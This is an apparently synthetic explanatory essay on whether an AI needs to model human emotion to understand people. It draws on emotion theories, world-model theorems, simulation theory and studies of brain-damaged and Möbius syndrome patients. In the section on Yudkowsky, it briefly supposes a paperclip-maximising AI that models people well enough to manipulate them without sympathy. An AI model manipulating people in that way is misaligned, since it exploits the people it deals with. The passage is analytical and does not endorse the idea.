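# Whether a General AI Must Model Human Emotion and Social Life, and How Far People Can Be Understood Without Direct Experience

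## What could it mean to model emotion, and to understand people?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), psychology and philosophy disagree about what a machine needs to understand people. Some hold that it needs emotions, a body or a social life of its own. Others hold that it can learn enough from text and conversation, or that it can model people from the outside, as it would model traffic. Philosophers were debating parts of this question long before computers existed, including how anyone knows another person's mind and whether someone who has never had a certain feeling can know what it is like. The question is now also a practical one, because people talk about their quarrels and grief with AI systems that learned about such things mostly from text.

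Much of the difficulty in this question comes from the words "model" and "understand", as one case shows. Suppose Carla and Joan want the same promotion, and Joan gets it. A week later Carla tells two colleagues that Joan falsified her sales figures. One of them, Amir, knows the figures are sound because he once checked them with Carla in the room. He types an account of this to an AI system and asks what he should do.

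The system has to work out from Amir's message alone that Carla does not believe her own story, because she saw the figures too. If she had missed that meeting, she might be making an honest mistake, and Amir could simply show her the numbers. The system also has to connect the story with the promotion, which Amir may not have done, and foresee that Carla may refuse to back down if he corrects her in front of the team. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and emotions to others and predict their behaviour from them. A system that advises Amir well has something inside it that does this, and the dispute is over what that something has to be.

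### Three senses of "model"

An emotion is a temporary state, such as fear or shame, that involves an appraisal of a situation, bodily change and a readiness to act. Affect is the broader category of states that feel good or bad with varying intensity, including moods and pain. A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion or bodily state. These are working definitions, since neither philosophers nor psychologists agree on how to define emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She judges the bear dangerous, her heart speeds up, she feels something unpleasant, her jaw drops, she is inclined to run, and her attention narrows to the bear. Theorists disagree about which of these parts make the episode fear, and a machine might have only some of them.

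The simplest way to model an emotion is to represent it as a variable. A system can hold information that stands for Carla's resentment and use it to predict what she will do. This internal model need not resemble resentment or feel like anything. A theory by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, which has interested computer scientists, shows how little such a model requires. Suppose you expect your favourite candidate to lose an election, and she wins. Your mind compares the news with what you believed and with what you wanted. You are surprised because the news contradicts your belief, and pleased because it matches your desire. Reisenzein's theory is about human emotion, and it holds that people experience the results of these comparisons. A programmer can use only the comparisons, apply them to Carla's hopes and Joan's promotion, and get "disappointed" as an output without anything in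 the program being disappointed.

Such variables can also arise without a programmer writing them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test message, a user said a coworker had taken credit for the user's work for months and had just won a promotion for it. The message did not mention anger, but before the model began its reply, its internal activity already resembled the pattern that the researchers had linked to anger.

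A second way to model an emotion is to simulate it. People do this when they predict another mind by putting their own into a similar state and seeing what happens. Amir might imagine losing the promotion himself, notice a flash of spite, and conclude that Carla felt the same. A machine could do this only if it had a state of its own that worked like an emotion, changing what it attends to, remembers or chooses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, survey attempts to build such states and add that having them does not imply feeling as humans do. One of their examples is a humanoid robot with a battery sensor. As its charge runs down, it moves less and with more caution, although nobody programmed a state labelled "anxiety". The robot uses this machinery only to guide its own behavior. To simulate Carla, a system would also have to run its machinery on her situation and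 keep the result separate from its own plans.

Language models don't cleanly separate representing an emotion from running one. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns in a model that track the emotions of people in a text also influence what the model writes and prefers. They call this "functional emotions" and stress that the mechanism may be very different from the human one.

The most demanding sense of modeling emotion is feeling it consciously. These experiments provide no evidence about whether a system with the right machinery would feel anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience in the model.

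### Theories of emotion and the need for a body

Whether a machine without a body could have an emotion, rather than only represent one, depends on what emotions are. William James tied emotion most closely to the body in 1884, when he identified an emotion with the feeling of bodily changes as they occur. Three later families of theory now dominate the discussion.

Basic emotion theory, which Silvan Tomkins and Paul Ekman developed, treats a small set of emotions as programs that evolved to deal with recurrent problems such as escaping predators. Ekman originally listed six: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Each program sets off rapid changes in the face, the voice and the nervous system, so a system without a body could run only part of it. Critics argue that nobody has convincingly shown that each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes, although some later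 reviews of the data are more favourable to the theory.

Appraisal theory starts from the observation that the same event can cause different emotions in different people. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion*, one person who loses a job is angry and another is overjoyed because they evaluate the event differently. Magda Arnold began the systematic study of these evaluations, or appraisals, in 1960. Richard Lazarus later divided them into six dimensions, including whether the event matters to the person's goals, whether it helps or harms those goals, who deserves blame or credit, and whether the person can cope. Working through such a list requires information about a person's goals but doesn't require a body. This makes appraisal theory the easiest of the theories to apply to machines, though only up to a point, since Lazarus and Klaus Scherer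 both count bodily change as part of the emotion that an appraisal sets off.

Psychological constructionists, such as James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, think that people construct each emotion as it happens, from ingredients that are not specific to emotion. One ingredient is core affect, a state of the nervous system that ranges from unpleasant to pleasant and from sleepy to activated. In Barrett's version, a person is afraid when she uses the concept of fear to categorise a highly unpleasant and highly activated state. If so, a machine that had learned the concept from books would have no state to categorise as fear unless its builders gave it one that worked like core affect.

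These theories are about having an emotion, however. None of them implies that a system needs a body in order to represent somebody else's.

### Four senses of "understand"

Understanding Carla may mean predicting that she will deny it, and that she will tell more people if the first two believe her. It may also mean applying social concepts to her correctly, such as recognizing that this is slander rather than gossip or a sincere warning, and that there is something vindictive in it. A system could predict her next move and still misclassify what she did. Understanding Joan may also mean knowing what it is like to walk into a room where everyone has heard the story. In ordinary speech, an understanding person is one who cares, and who would want to help Joan for her own sake.

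Carla shows that someone can have some of these without the others. She understands Joan rather well. She has picked the lie that will do the most damage, she knows what to call it, and she may know from her own life exactly how humiliation feels, but she lacks the fourth thing.

Discussions of machines and people often use "empathy" for several different things, and the word has no agreed technical definition. Cuff (2014), in *Empathy*, reviewed forty-three definitions. The psychologist Batson (2011), in *These Things Called Empathy*, counted eight states that the word is used for, and pointed out that researchers use it to answer two different questions: how one person knows what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads one person to respond with care to another's suffering. In his example, a friend tells you over lunch that she is losing her job. Knowing that she is hurt and scared,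 because she says so and is crying, is cognitive empathy. Coming to feel something like what she feels, such as becoming scared yourself, is affective empathy. Feeling sorry for her and wanting to help for her sake is concern.

Cognitive empathy includes any knowledge of another person's mental state, however it was gained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* points out that someone who infers that a woman is sad from her diagnosis of depression has cognitive empathy, even without any sense of her sadness "from the inside". By that standard, a machine that reads Amir's message correctly has cognitive empathy too, but it may or may not have anything more.

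Sharing a feeling does not guarantee concern either. People who share another person's pain can be so overwhelmed that they attend only to their own discomfort, and some philosophers think that a detached recognition of need can be enough to produce concern. Batson cites a study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress when they saw an infant cry, while low-risk parents reported more sympathy. Being upset by someone's suffering is evidently different from being concerned for them. Batson also notes that concern does not require accurate knowledge of someone's state, though help based on a wrong belief about it is unlikely to meet their need.

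So the question whether AI must model emotion in order to understand people changes with the senses one picks. Of the twelve possible pairs, these six matter most to the dispute:

| If "model" means | and "understand" means | then the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|
| representing emotions as variables | predicting people | how much accuracy the variables add, which experiments can measure |
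| representing emotions as variables | applying social concepts | whether a record of who believed and wanted what is enough to tell slander from an honest mistake |
| running emotion-like machinery | predicting people | whether simulation achieves anything that inference from evidence cannot |
| running emotion-like machinery | caring | whether a goal of helping someone is enough, or care must also steer attention and choice as emotions do |
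| having feelings | predicting people | whether feeling adds anything to the machinery that goes with it |
| having feelings | knowing what a state is like | how far testimony and imagination can replace having had the feeling |

One can consistently hold that a machine needs feelings to know what humiliation is like but not to predict what a humiliated person will do. Evidence of one ability is often weak evidence of another. For instance, a high score on a test of prediction doesn't show that a machine knows what an emotion is like.

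### How a language model learns about people

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers give it an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, including fiction, news, forum threads and conversations. At each point in a text, the network assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example "I want a scoop of", which most people would finish with "ice cream".

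Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, the company's plain-language account of research by Sofroniew and colleagues, explains why a language model would learn to track emotion. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. A network that tracks such differences will predict the text better, so training favours tracking them.

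In the second stage, post-training, developers train the network to produce the replies of a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. In one standard method, people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the network more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Developers cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation. Anthropic's researchers suggest that in situations the developers' instructions don't cover, the network may rely on what it learned about human behaviour in the first stage.

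A model, then, learns about feelings and relations mostly from indirect data, which is evidence that comes through other people's words, recordings or behaviour. Direct experience would mean having had the feeling or taken part in the relation oneself. The network might get a paragraph about envying a colleague, written by someone who felt the envy, saw it in someone else or made it up. Post-training changes this less than one might expect. Li and colleagues observe that a model that learns from people's ratings never experiences whether its comforting replies help anyone. It learns which phrases the raters liked. Training on images adds another kind of indirect data.

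Unlike language models, children start with direct experience. Drawing on the psychologist Herbert Clark, Kennington describes a child learning first words in a shared place, from people who are looking at the same thing and doing something with it. Current estimates are that the child needs only a few million words to do this. But people also learn much of what they know about each other indirectly. Most people who can say something sensible about soldiers under fire have never been under fire themselves. So we can't judge how good a model's knowledge is just from the fact that it is second-hand.

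### The main positions

Those who think indirect data can be enough to understand people argue that a system that predicts human writing well enough must already track what people feel and why, whether or not it feels anything itself. Some philosophers object that prediction is not enough for concepts such as slander, because applying them to new cases requires sharing the concerns that give them their point, or at least being able to adopt those concerns.

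Kennington thinks language models can understand language abstractly, but that without embodied and emotional experience they are at a disadvantage in understanding the deeper meanings of words. Li and colleagues focus more on mechanisms than on experience, and think AI would benefit from emotion-like states of its own. Critics reply that such states would not be useful for most tasks.

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician Mumford (2026) argues that AI lacks participation in society. He distinguishes answering questions about society from vast reading from learning one's place in it, and says an AI office assistant would have to start as an apprentice, get to know its coworkers and remember its mistakes. He also assumes that the assistant will have to read its coworkers' emotions while having none. On feelings, he therefore sides with those who would model people from outside,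 but he disagrees with them about whether reading is enough.

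## Must a capable agent contain a model of the people around it?

The positions above disagree about what kind of model of people a machine needs, but mostly assume it needs one. Since 1970, researchers have tried to prove this assumption mathematically by showing that any agent that performs well enough must contain a model of its environment, however its designers built it. Most environments that matter include people, so such a proof would apply to models of people too.

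### The good regulator theorem

The oldest attempt to answer this question comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators such as an airport control tower, whose job is to keep outcomes steady despite snow and mechanical emergencies. They counted a regulator as successful if it made outcomes as predictable as possible, and proved that the simplest successful regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must model its environment.

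The proof establishes much less than that. Conant and Ashby admitted that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these needlessly complex. A worse problem is that "model" is defined so loosely that a device that simply copies its input to its output could qualify, as John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a real model must make predictions about the system that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, but it shows only that an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment. These beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones.

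Wentworth also offers a fix, which is easy to apply to people. Suppose an assistant learns in the morning that Carla lost the promotion, but learns only in the afternoon whether it must ask her a favour or choose someone to review Joan's work. Until then, it has to keep whatever might matter for either task. Wentworth shows that if the possible tasks are varied enough, an assistant that performs as well as possible while storing as little information as possible keeps exactly the probabilities that the morning's evidence supports.

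### How to read a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger result about agents that are good but not perfect. Their environment has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses between at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see the whole state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of those probabilities. If the environment includes people, the probabilities reflect how they react to the agent's actions.

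The agent is a "goal-conditioned policy", a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Goals can be sequences of steps and can include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The only assumption about the agent's competence is a limit on its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training.

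In the proof, we extract the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a manager approves requests with probability 0.8 when she is calm, and we want to know whether an agent has learned this. We give it the goal of making ten requests while she is calm and getting either at most r approvals or more than r. Its first action commits it to one side. For r = 7, a perfect agent bets on "more than 7", which has a 68% chance. For r = 8, it switches to "at most 8", which has a 62% chance. If the manager approved with probability 0.1, the switch would come at r = 1. So someone who sees only the agent's bets can estimate the probability from where it switches. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole model.

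An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error bound is about 0.06. An agent with a much worse δ of 0.9 gives roughly the same precision if the guarantee extends to goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that pursues long goals unreliably must have an accurate model. But the bound allows larger relative errors for rare events. If the manager loses her temper in one conversation in a thousand, the first agent's estimate could be off by nearly five times the true probability and still satisfy the bound. A competent agent that knows what people usually do may therefore still be badly wrong about their rare behavior.

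Real agents rarely meet a guarantee that covers every goal, so the researchers also tested the method on agents that did not meet it. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents. If an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, it can choose perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover even a rough estimate of those probabilities from such an agent's choices.

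The goals in their proof are simple navigation tasks for a lone agent. Since these are enough to force a world model, and world models can support social cognition, they doubt that we need social complexity to explain how such abilities arose. I think this only partly answers whether an AI needs a social life. An agent trained in a maze learns a model of the maze, and the theorem doesn't imply that its model will include people unless there are people in its environment. The argument does weaken the idea that an agent needs companions to develop internal models at all.

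### When the agent cannot see the whole state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with a limited view of the world, which matters here because nobody can see the whole state of another person. It also extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below one half. An agent that knew nothing could get at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin over every either-or bet, so a looser limit on δ would not show that an agent had a world model. The paper also shows that competence at goals with just two alternatives is enough, a much smaller class of goals than the original theorem used.

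Cifuentes acknowledges a limitation of the extension to hidden states. The goals still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. An example is "get approval while the manager is in fact calm". Most real tasks are more like "get approval", where success is visible, and the proof doesn't work for goals defined by what the agent observes. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the hidden probabilities. This limits what we can conclude about hidden feelings from the result.

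### What is it worth to know that someone is angry?

A small example deals with hidden feelings more directly. An assistant needs a manager's approval, which is worth 1. The manager is calm with probability 0.7 and angry with probability 0.3, and she approves with probability 0.8 if calm and 0.1 if angry. The assistant can ask at once, or it can wait, which lowers the payoff by 0.1 but ensures she is calm.

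| What the assistant does | Earns if she is calm | Earns if she is angry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks at once | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Always waits | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Waits only if she is angry | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The last policy, which tracks her anger, averages 0.07 more per request than the best policy that ignores her mood. Choosing at random between asking and waiting doesn't help, since the average falls between 0.59 and 0.70. So any assistant that averages more than 0.70 must treat her differently when she is angry, and it can do that only if something inside it differs between when she is angry and when she isn't.

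The tracking doesn't have to be perfect. If the assistant misreads her mood equally often in both directions, it earns 0.77 minus a quarter of its error rate, so it beats always waiting as long as it is wrong less than 28% of the time.

Now suppose that she writes the same "Yes?" in either mood, and that only an earlier exchange shows that she is angry. The assistant can then tell the moods apart only from its memory of that exchange. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a general version of this. If two histories end with the same observation but clearly favour opposite bets, an agent whose memory treats them alike must do badly on at least one. An agent with low enough average regret over such cases must therefore distinguish the histories in its memory. The theorem avoids the trouble with goals that refer to hidden states, because its bets are about future observations.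 It also allows an agent to fail at some tasks if it does well on average.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar theorem and test it in a tiny simulated world. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork, where it must go up or down to reach its goal. In half the cases, a hidden condition swaps the controls, so that "up" moves it down. Always committing to one arm would succeed half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often failed to commit to either arm, while one that could see its last few steps and actions succeeded 88% of the time. The researchers then tried to identify the hidden condition from the networks' internal activity. When an agent first reached the fork, they did no better than chance. After it had entered an arm and come back, they were right at least 97% of the time for the networks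 with memory, but still no better than chance for the one without.

### What the theorems leave open

This leaves open how the agent represents information about anger. In the example, asking at once is better whenever the probability that the manager is angry is below one in seven, so the assistant only needs to tell whether the probability is below that threshold. It might do this from the length of her messages, without representing anything else about anger.

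More varied tasks require an agent to make finer distinctions. If the penalty for waiting is 0.35 instead of 0.1, the cutoff moves from one in seven to one in two. An assistant that does well at every possible penalty has to track how probable anger is. Nayebi similarly proves that an agent's bets at many different odds reveal how likely it considers an event, whereas bets at even odds reveal only whether it considers the event more likely than not. Other tasks might depend on whom she is angry with, or whether an apology would help. An agent that handled all of them would have information about much of what anger does, though it could still store that information in a form psychologists would not recognise.

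The agent also wouldn't have to feel anything. The assistant in the last row of the table needs a variable that differs between two cases, and the calculation is the same whether or not having that variable feels like something. Nayebi compares lasting variables of this kind to emotions because they can influence an agent's attention, learning and choices across many tasks, but presents this as a claim about how the agent is organised, not about experience. The theorems don't require the agent to simulate anger either. They are all consistent with an office assistant that Mumford imagines, which reads its coworkers' emotions while having none.

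The theorems imply nothing about emotions that make no difference to the task. If there is no penalty for waiting, the assistant should always wait. If the penalty is 0.7 or more, it has nothing to gain from waiting, even when the manager is angry. In both cases, tracking her mood doesn't help. An assistant that considers only the immediate result would also ask at once in either mood, because an angry manager sometimes approves and waiting never produces an immediate approval. Yamin and colleagues make the general point that an agent need not distinguish hidden conditions that call for the same actions. An agent could therefore be very capable around people without knowing about a grief that never affects its work.

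These results also don't cover questions about what a person would have done in different circumstances. Suppose the assistant asks at once and the manager refuses. Would she have approved if it had waited? Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of what tends to follow each action does not, in general, answer such questions. They matter a good deal in judging people. Whether Carla acted out of spite, for example, depends partly on whether she would have told the same story if Joan had lost the promotion. An agent could predict what Carla will do next without being able to answer that question.

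### Does an AI need the human shortcut?

The theorems also don't specify how an agent could get its information about people. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans get it in a peculiar way that a machine need not copy. He thinks a brain is so complex that a person who tried to understand one by observing it and building a theory from nothing, as we do with gravity or a car, would not find good hypotheses in a lifetime. But each of us already has a brain very similar to other people's and can use it to simulate theirs, which he calls empathy.

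On his account, an AI could instead set aside some computing power for a separate model of the person, perhaps built on quite different principles from its own mind, and keep the two from mixing. To the AI, the other mind would be "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger." He distinguishes this kind of modeling from sympathy, which is hurting when someone else hurts and can be a motive to help. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could predict people well enough to manipulate them without having any sympathy for them.

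As an argument about what is possible, this fits the theorems, which don't limit how an agent represents people. But "just a little bigger" is doubtful. Yudkowsky says humans need the shortcut because brains are complex, and they are just as complex when a machine studies them. An AI that models people directly, without the shortcut, faces the same problem that he says humans can't solve. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own theorem. They argue that if general competence requires an accurate model of the world, then achieving it is at least as hard as learning such a model, and the complexity and unpredictability of real systems limit how well anyone can do that.

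People are hard to model even by that standard, because they react to being predicted. *Position* (2024), a paper on how researchers test theory of mind in language models, notes that an agent's best course of action depends on the policies of the agents around it. Those policies can change. If the manager notices that the assistant only ever approaches her in a good mood, she may start refusing on principle. The theorem from Richens and colleagues assumes fixed probabilities, so to apply it here we would have to include what she has noticed in the state, which makes the model bigger again.

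Still, I think an agent needs less than Yudkowsky's description suggests. It has to predict what people do, in as much detail as its tasks require, but it doesn't have to model a brain. The assistant's gain of 0.07, for example, came from a single distinction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same point about models in general, using the example of a weather forecasting model, which captures only the aspects of the atmosphere that matter to the forecast.

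An AI can also learn from more than one person could observe in a lifetime. Training on text already rewards a language model for tracking what people feel. Zhu points out that the text is full of actions and their consequences, so the same training can teach the model what people's actions tend to lead to.

The text also contains the results of the human shortcut, because novelists, letter writers and people writing about their relatives have used their own minds to work out what others felt and then written it down. A language model that learns from them doesn't have to build a theory of people from nothing, a task Yudkowsky thought hopeless for a human. Many of its hypotheses come from people who put themselves into someone else's state, even if the model never does so itself.

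Vast data does not remove the burden entirely, though. An assistant can learn from it that managers are angry 30% of the time, but not whether this one is angry today. In the fork experiment, training could not reveal the hidden condition in advance, so the agents had to try an arm and see what happened. Richens and colleagues likewise expect that an agent that can't learn a good enough model beforehand will have to learn some things on the job, only as fast as the world responds. People can be slow to respond, and they may stop trusting the agent after a failed experiment. More data of the same kind also helps little with situations that people rarely write about.

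The human shortcut is limited too, because it works best on minds like one's own. Yudkowsky runs into this limit when he asks readers to imagine how a mind with no sympathy sees a human being. He warns that putting themselves in its place won't help, because even hating an enemy is the wrong state to be in. He suggests they think of themselves as a woodsaw with levers on it.

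## How do people read each other's feelings?

Yudkowsky's idea that people understand one another by using their own minds to simulate other people's is part of a long dispute in philosophy and psychology. The three main sides disagree about what a mind without feelings could do.

Suppose Dan has told his friends that he passed his driving test. At dinner, someone mentions seeing him take it again that morning. Dan goes red, looks down at his plate and says he should go. His friend Ruth realises that he is ashamed. How does she know?

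### Theory, simulation and interaction

According to one account, called "theory-theory", Ruth uses a theory about people to work out what Dan feels. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, who developed this view, argue that children learn about people as scientists do, by making predictions and revising their ideas when the predictions fail. Children end up with generalisations about how beliefs, desires and situations lead to feelings, and how feelings lead to behaviour. Ruth knows that Dan wants his friends to think well of him, and she can tell that he now believes they have caught him in a lie. People in that position tend to feel ashamed, and ashamed people tend to look away and leave, so Ruth infers that Dan is probably ashamed. She need not go through these steps consciously.

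Saxe and Houlihan (2018), in *Formalizing emotion concepts within a Bayesian model of theory of mind*, defend a related modern view. They point out that a facial expression on its own is ambiguous, and argue that observers identify specific emotions by inferring how a person appraises an event, given her goals, beliefs and moral values. In a Bayesian model, the observer multiplies how likely each emotion is in that situation by how likely the behaviour would be if the person felt it. Suppose Ruth sees Dan go red after being caught. If being caught is six times as likely to make him ashamed as angry, but he is twice as likely to go red when angry as when ashamed, she should think shame three times as likely as anger.

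Theory-theory predicts that a mind without emotions, such as a machine that had never felt shame, could infer other people's feelings if it had enough evidence to learn a theory of how minds work. Gopnik has argued that people also know their own minds by applying this theory to themselves, which would mean that first-hand feeling has no special authority.

Simulation theorists think Ruth can do without most of this theory because she can use her own mind to simulate Dan's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal launched the modern version in 1986, though Gordon finds the idea in David Hume and Adam Smith. Ruth imagines that her friends have just found out she lied to them. She adjusts for differences between herself and Dan, such as how much more the test matters to him. Her own emotional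 processes produce something like shame, which she attributes to Dan.

Simulation theorists disagree about the details. Alvin Goldman thinks Ruth has to identify her own reaction before she can attribute it to Dan. Gordon thinks she can skip this step, because in her imagination she is already Dan, looking at the dinner table. Heal defends simulation mainly as a way to follow other people's reasoning and claims less for it as a way to understand their emotions. Goldman also distinguishes this deliberate imagining, which he calls high-level simulation, from a fast, automatic low-level kind, in which seeing a face triggers a matching state in the observer. Someone who could not feel shame could not simulate it in either way and would have to rely on theory, which Goldman accepts that people sometimes use.

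The philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who defends interaction theory, objects that both accounts turn Ruth into a spectator. People may theorise or simulate when a stranger puzzles them, but Ruth is having dinner with a friend. She has been responding to faces, voices and gestures since infancy, and this practice lets her see the shame in Dan's blush and lowered eyes without inferring a hidden feeling. She changes the subject, then carries on if Dan relaxes or tries something else if he snaps at her. For Gallagher, much of her understanding consists in this exchange. A mind with no emotions and no history of dealing with people could still slowly draw conclusions about Dan, but it would respond to him clumsily during the dinner. Interaction theory's prediction is less clear for someone who lacks only shame and has spent her life among people who feel it.

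### Patients who lost an emotion

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from brain damage. In 2005, Goldman and Chandra Sripada collected cases of people who had trouble both feeling an emotion and recognising it in faces. The best known is a woman referred to as S.M. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain that helps people react to threats. She felt remarkably little fear and was bad at recognising it in photographs of faces. Another patient, N.K., had damage to the insula and neighbouring areas. He felt less disgust than other people in revolting situations and had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices. The evidence for anger is more indirect. Volunteers who took a drug that blocks dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in aggression, became worse at recognising angry faces.

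People with psychopathy show a similar pattern. According to Marsh (2013), in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, they feel less fear than others and are worse at recognising it.

Simulation theory predicts such pairs. If Ruth recognises disgust using her own capacity for disgust, then damage to that capacity should impair her recognition of disgust but not of sadness. Theory-theorists can also explain the pairs, but only with an extra assumption, for instance that the brain happens to store knowledge about disgusted faces next to the machinery that produces disgust.

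Goldman and Sripada also considered four ways low-level simulation might work. The observer might generate one emotion after another in herself until she finds one that would produce the expression she sees. She might copy the expression with her own muscles and then feel the emotion that goes with it, which they call reverse simulation. Her brain might produce the sensations of making the expression without using the muscles, in an "as if" loop. Or seeing the expression might trigger the emotion directly. Goldman later showed some preference for this last option.

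In the same year, however, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported that S.M. rarely looked at people's eyes, which carry much of the information that distinguishes a frightened face. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as anyone. She still had no amygdala, so her difficulty seems to have been in gathering the evidence rather than interpreting it. The improvement lasted only as long as the instruction, which suggests that the amygdala normally directs a person's gaze to what matters. A simulation theorist could reply that steering attention is part of what fear does, but steering attention need not involve sharing the other person's fear.

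She also knew more about fear than her scores on faces suggest. She could recognise fear in voices, although some other patients with amygdala damage could not. The British Psychological Society notes that she also talks appropriately about fear and anxiety. She had learned when people are afraid and how they talk about it.

In 2013, researchers asked S.M. and two other patients with the same kind of damage to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks, compared with three of twelve healthy volunteers. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes the patients gasping and trying to tear off their masks. Afterwards they said the sensations were completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected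 the opposite, because his earlier work on mice had shown that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

So S.M. could still feel fear, but the outside events that usually cause it no longer did. This still fits low-level simulation, since a frightened face is an outside event and would no longer set off any fear for her to recognise. But she is no longer an example of someone who fails to recognise an emotion because she cannot feel it. N.K. is a better example, because where he looked cannot explain why he missed disgust in voices. Still, he is a single patient, his injury covered several brain areas, and he was less prone to disgust rather than incapable of it.

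### Recognising expressions that one cannot make

Reverse simulation is easier to test because some people cannot move their faces. Möbius syndrome is a rare condition, present from birth, that causes partial or complete facial paralysis. If people recognise a smile by copying it, those with the syndrome should find smiles hard to recognise.

Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto compared 37 adults with Möbius syndrome with 37 matched controls in 2010. According to Bate, Cook and colleagues (2013) in *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence*, participants looked at 42 faces online and chose from a list of seven emotions, plus "neutral" and "other". The two groups were equally accurate, and those who said they could make more expressions did no better than those who could make fewer. This was by far the largest such study, but choosing a label for a photograph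 with no time limit is fairly easy and might not reveal a small deficit. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* also criticises the study for assessing the participants' performance and their neurological problems only indirectly.

Other studies did find deficits. In the earliest, from 1984, participants watched videos of people playing slot machines and had to guess the size of the jackpot from the player's face. All 300 controls managed this, but the one woman with Möbius syndrome could not do it at all. Bate and colleagues found that five of their six participants were impaired on at least one of three tests of expression recognition. But five of the six also had trouble with basic vision or with recognising faces or objects, since the syndrome often affects the eyes and sometimes the brain more widely. The results also did not match the severity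 of the paralysis. In a test with blended expressions, the man with the most mobile face recognised 2 of 20 angry faces (his controls averaged 18), while a woman who could only pucker her mouth slightly recognised all 20.

Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, therefore looked at individuals instead of averages. They reasoned that if copying expressions is necessary, nobody born with severe facial paralysis should perform normally. They gave 11 people with Möbius syndrome five difficult tasks, such as naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, reading a state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from forced ones. Nine fell short of the strict standard for normal performance on at least one task. The other two met it on all five, compared with 25 highly educated young adults, and tended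 to make the same mistakes as these controls. One of the two was among the most severely paralysed in the study.

Two people are enough to refute the claim that copying expressions is necessary, but not to show that copying never helps. Japee and colleagues (2023), in *Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception*, found that participants with Möbius syndrome needed stronger facial expressions than controls did to notice them, but had no such difficulty with emotion in body posture and movement. De Stefani and Sessa (2023), in *Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space*, found that 11 people with the syndrome saw sadness, fear, anger and disgust as less intense than controls did.

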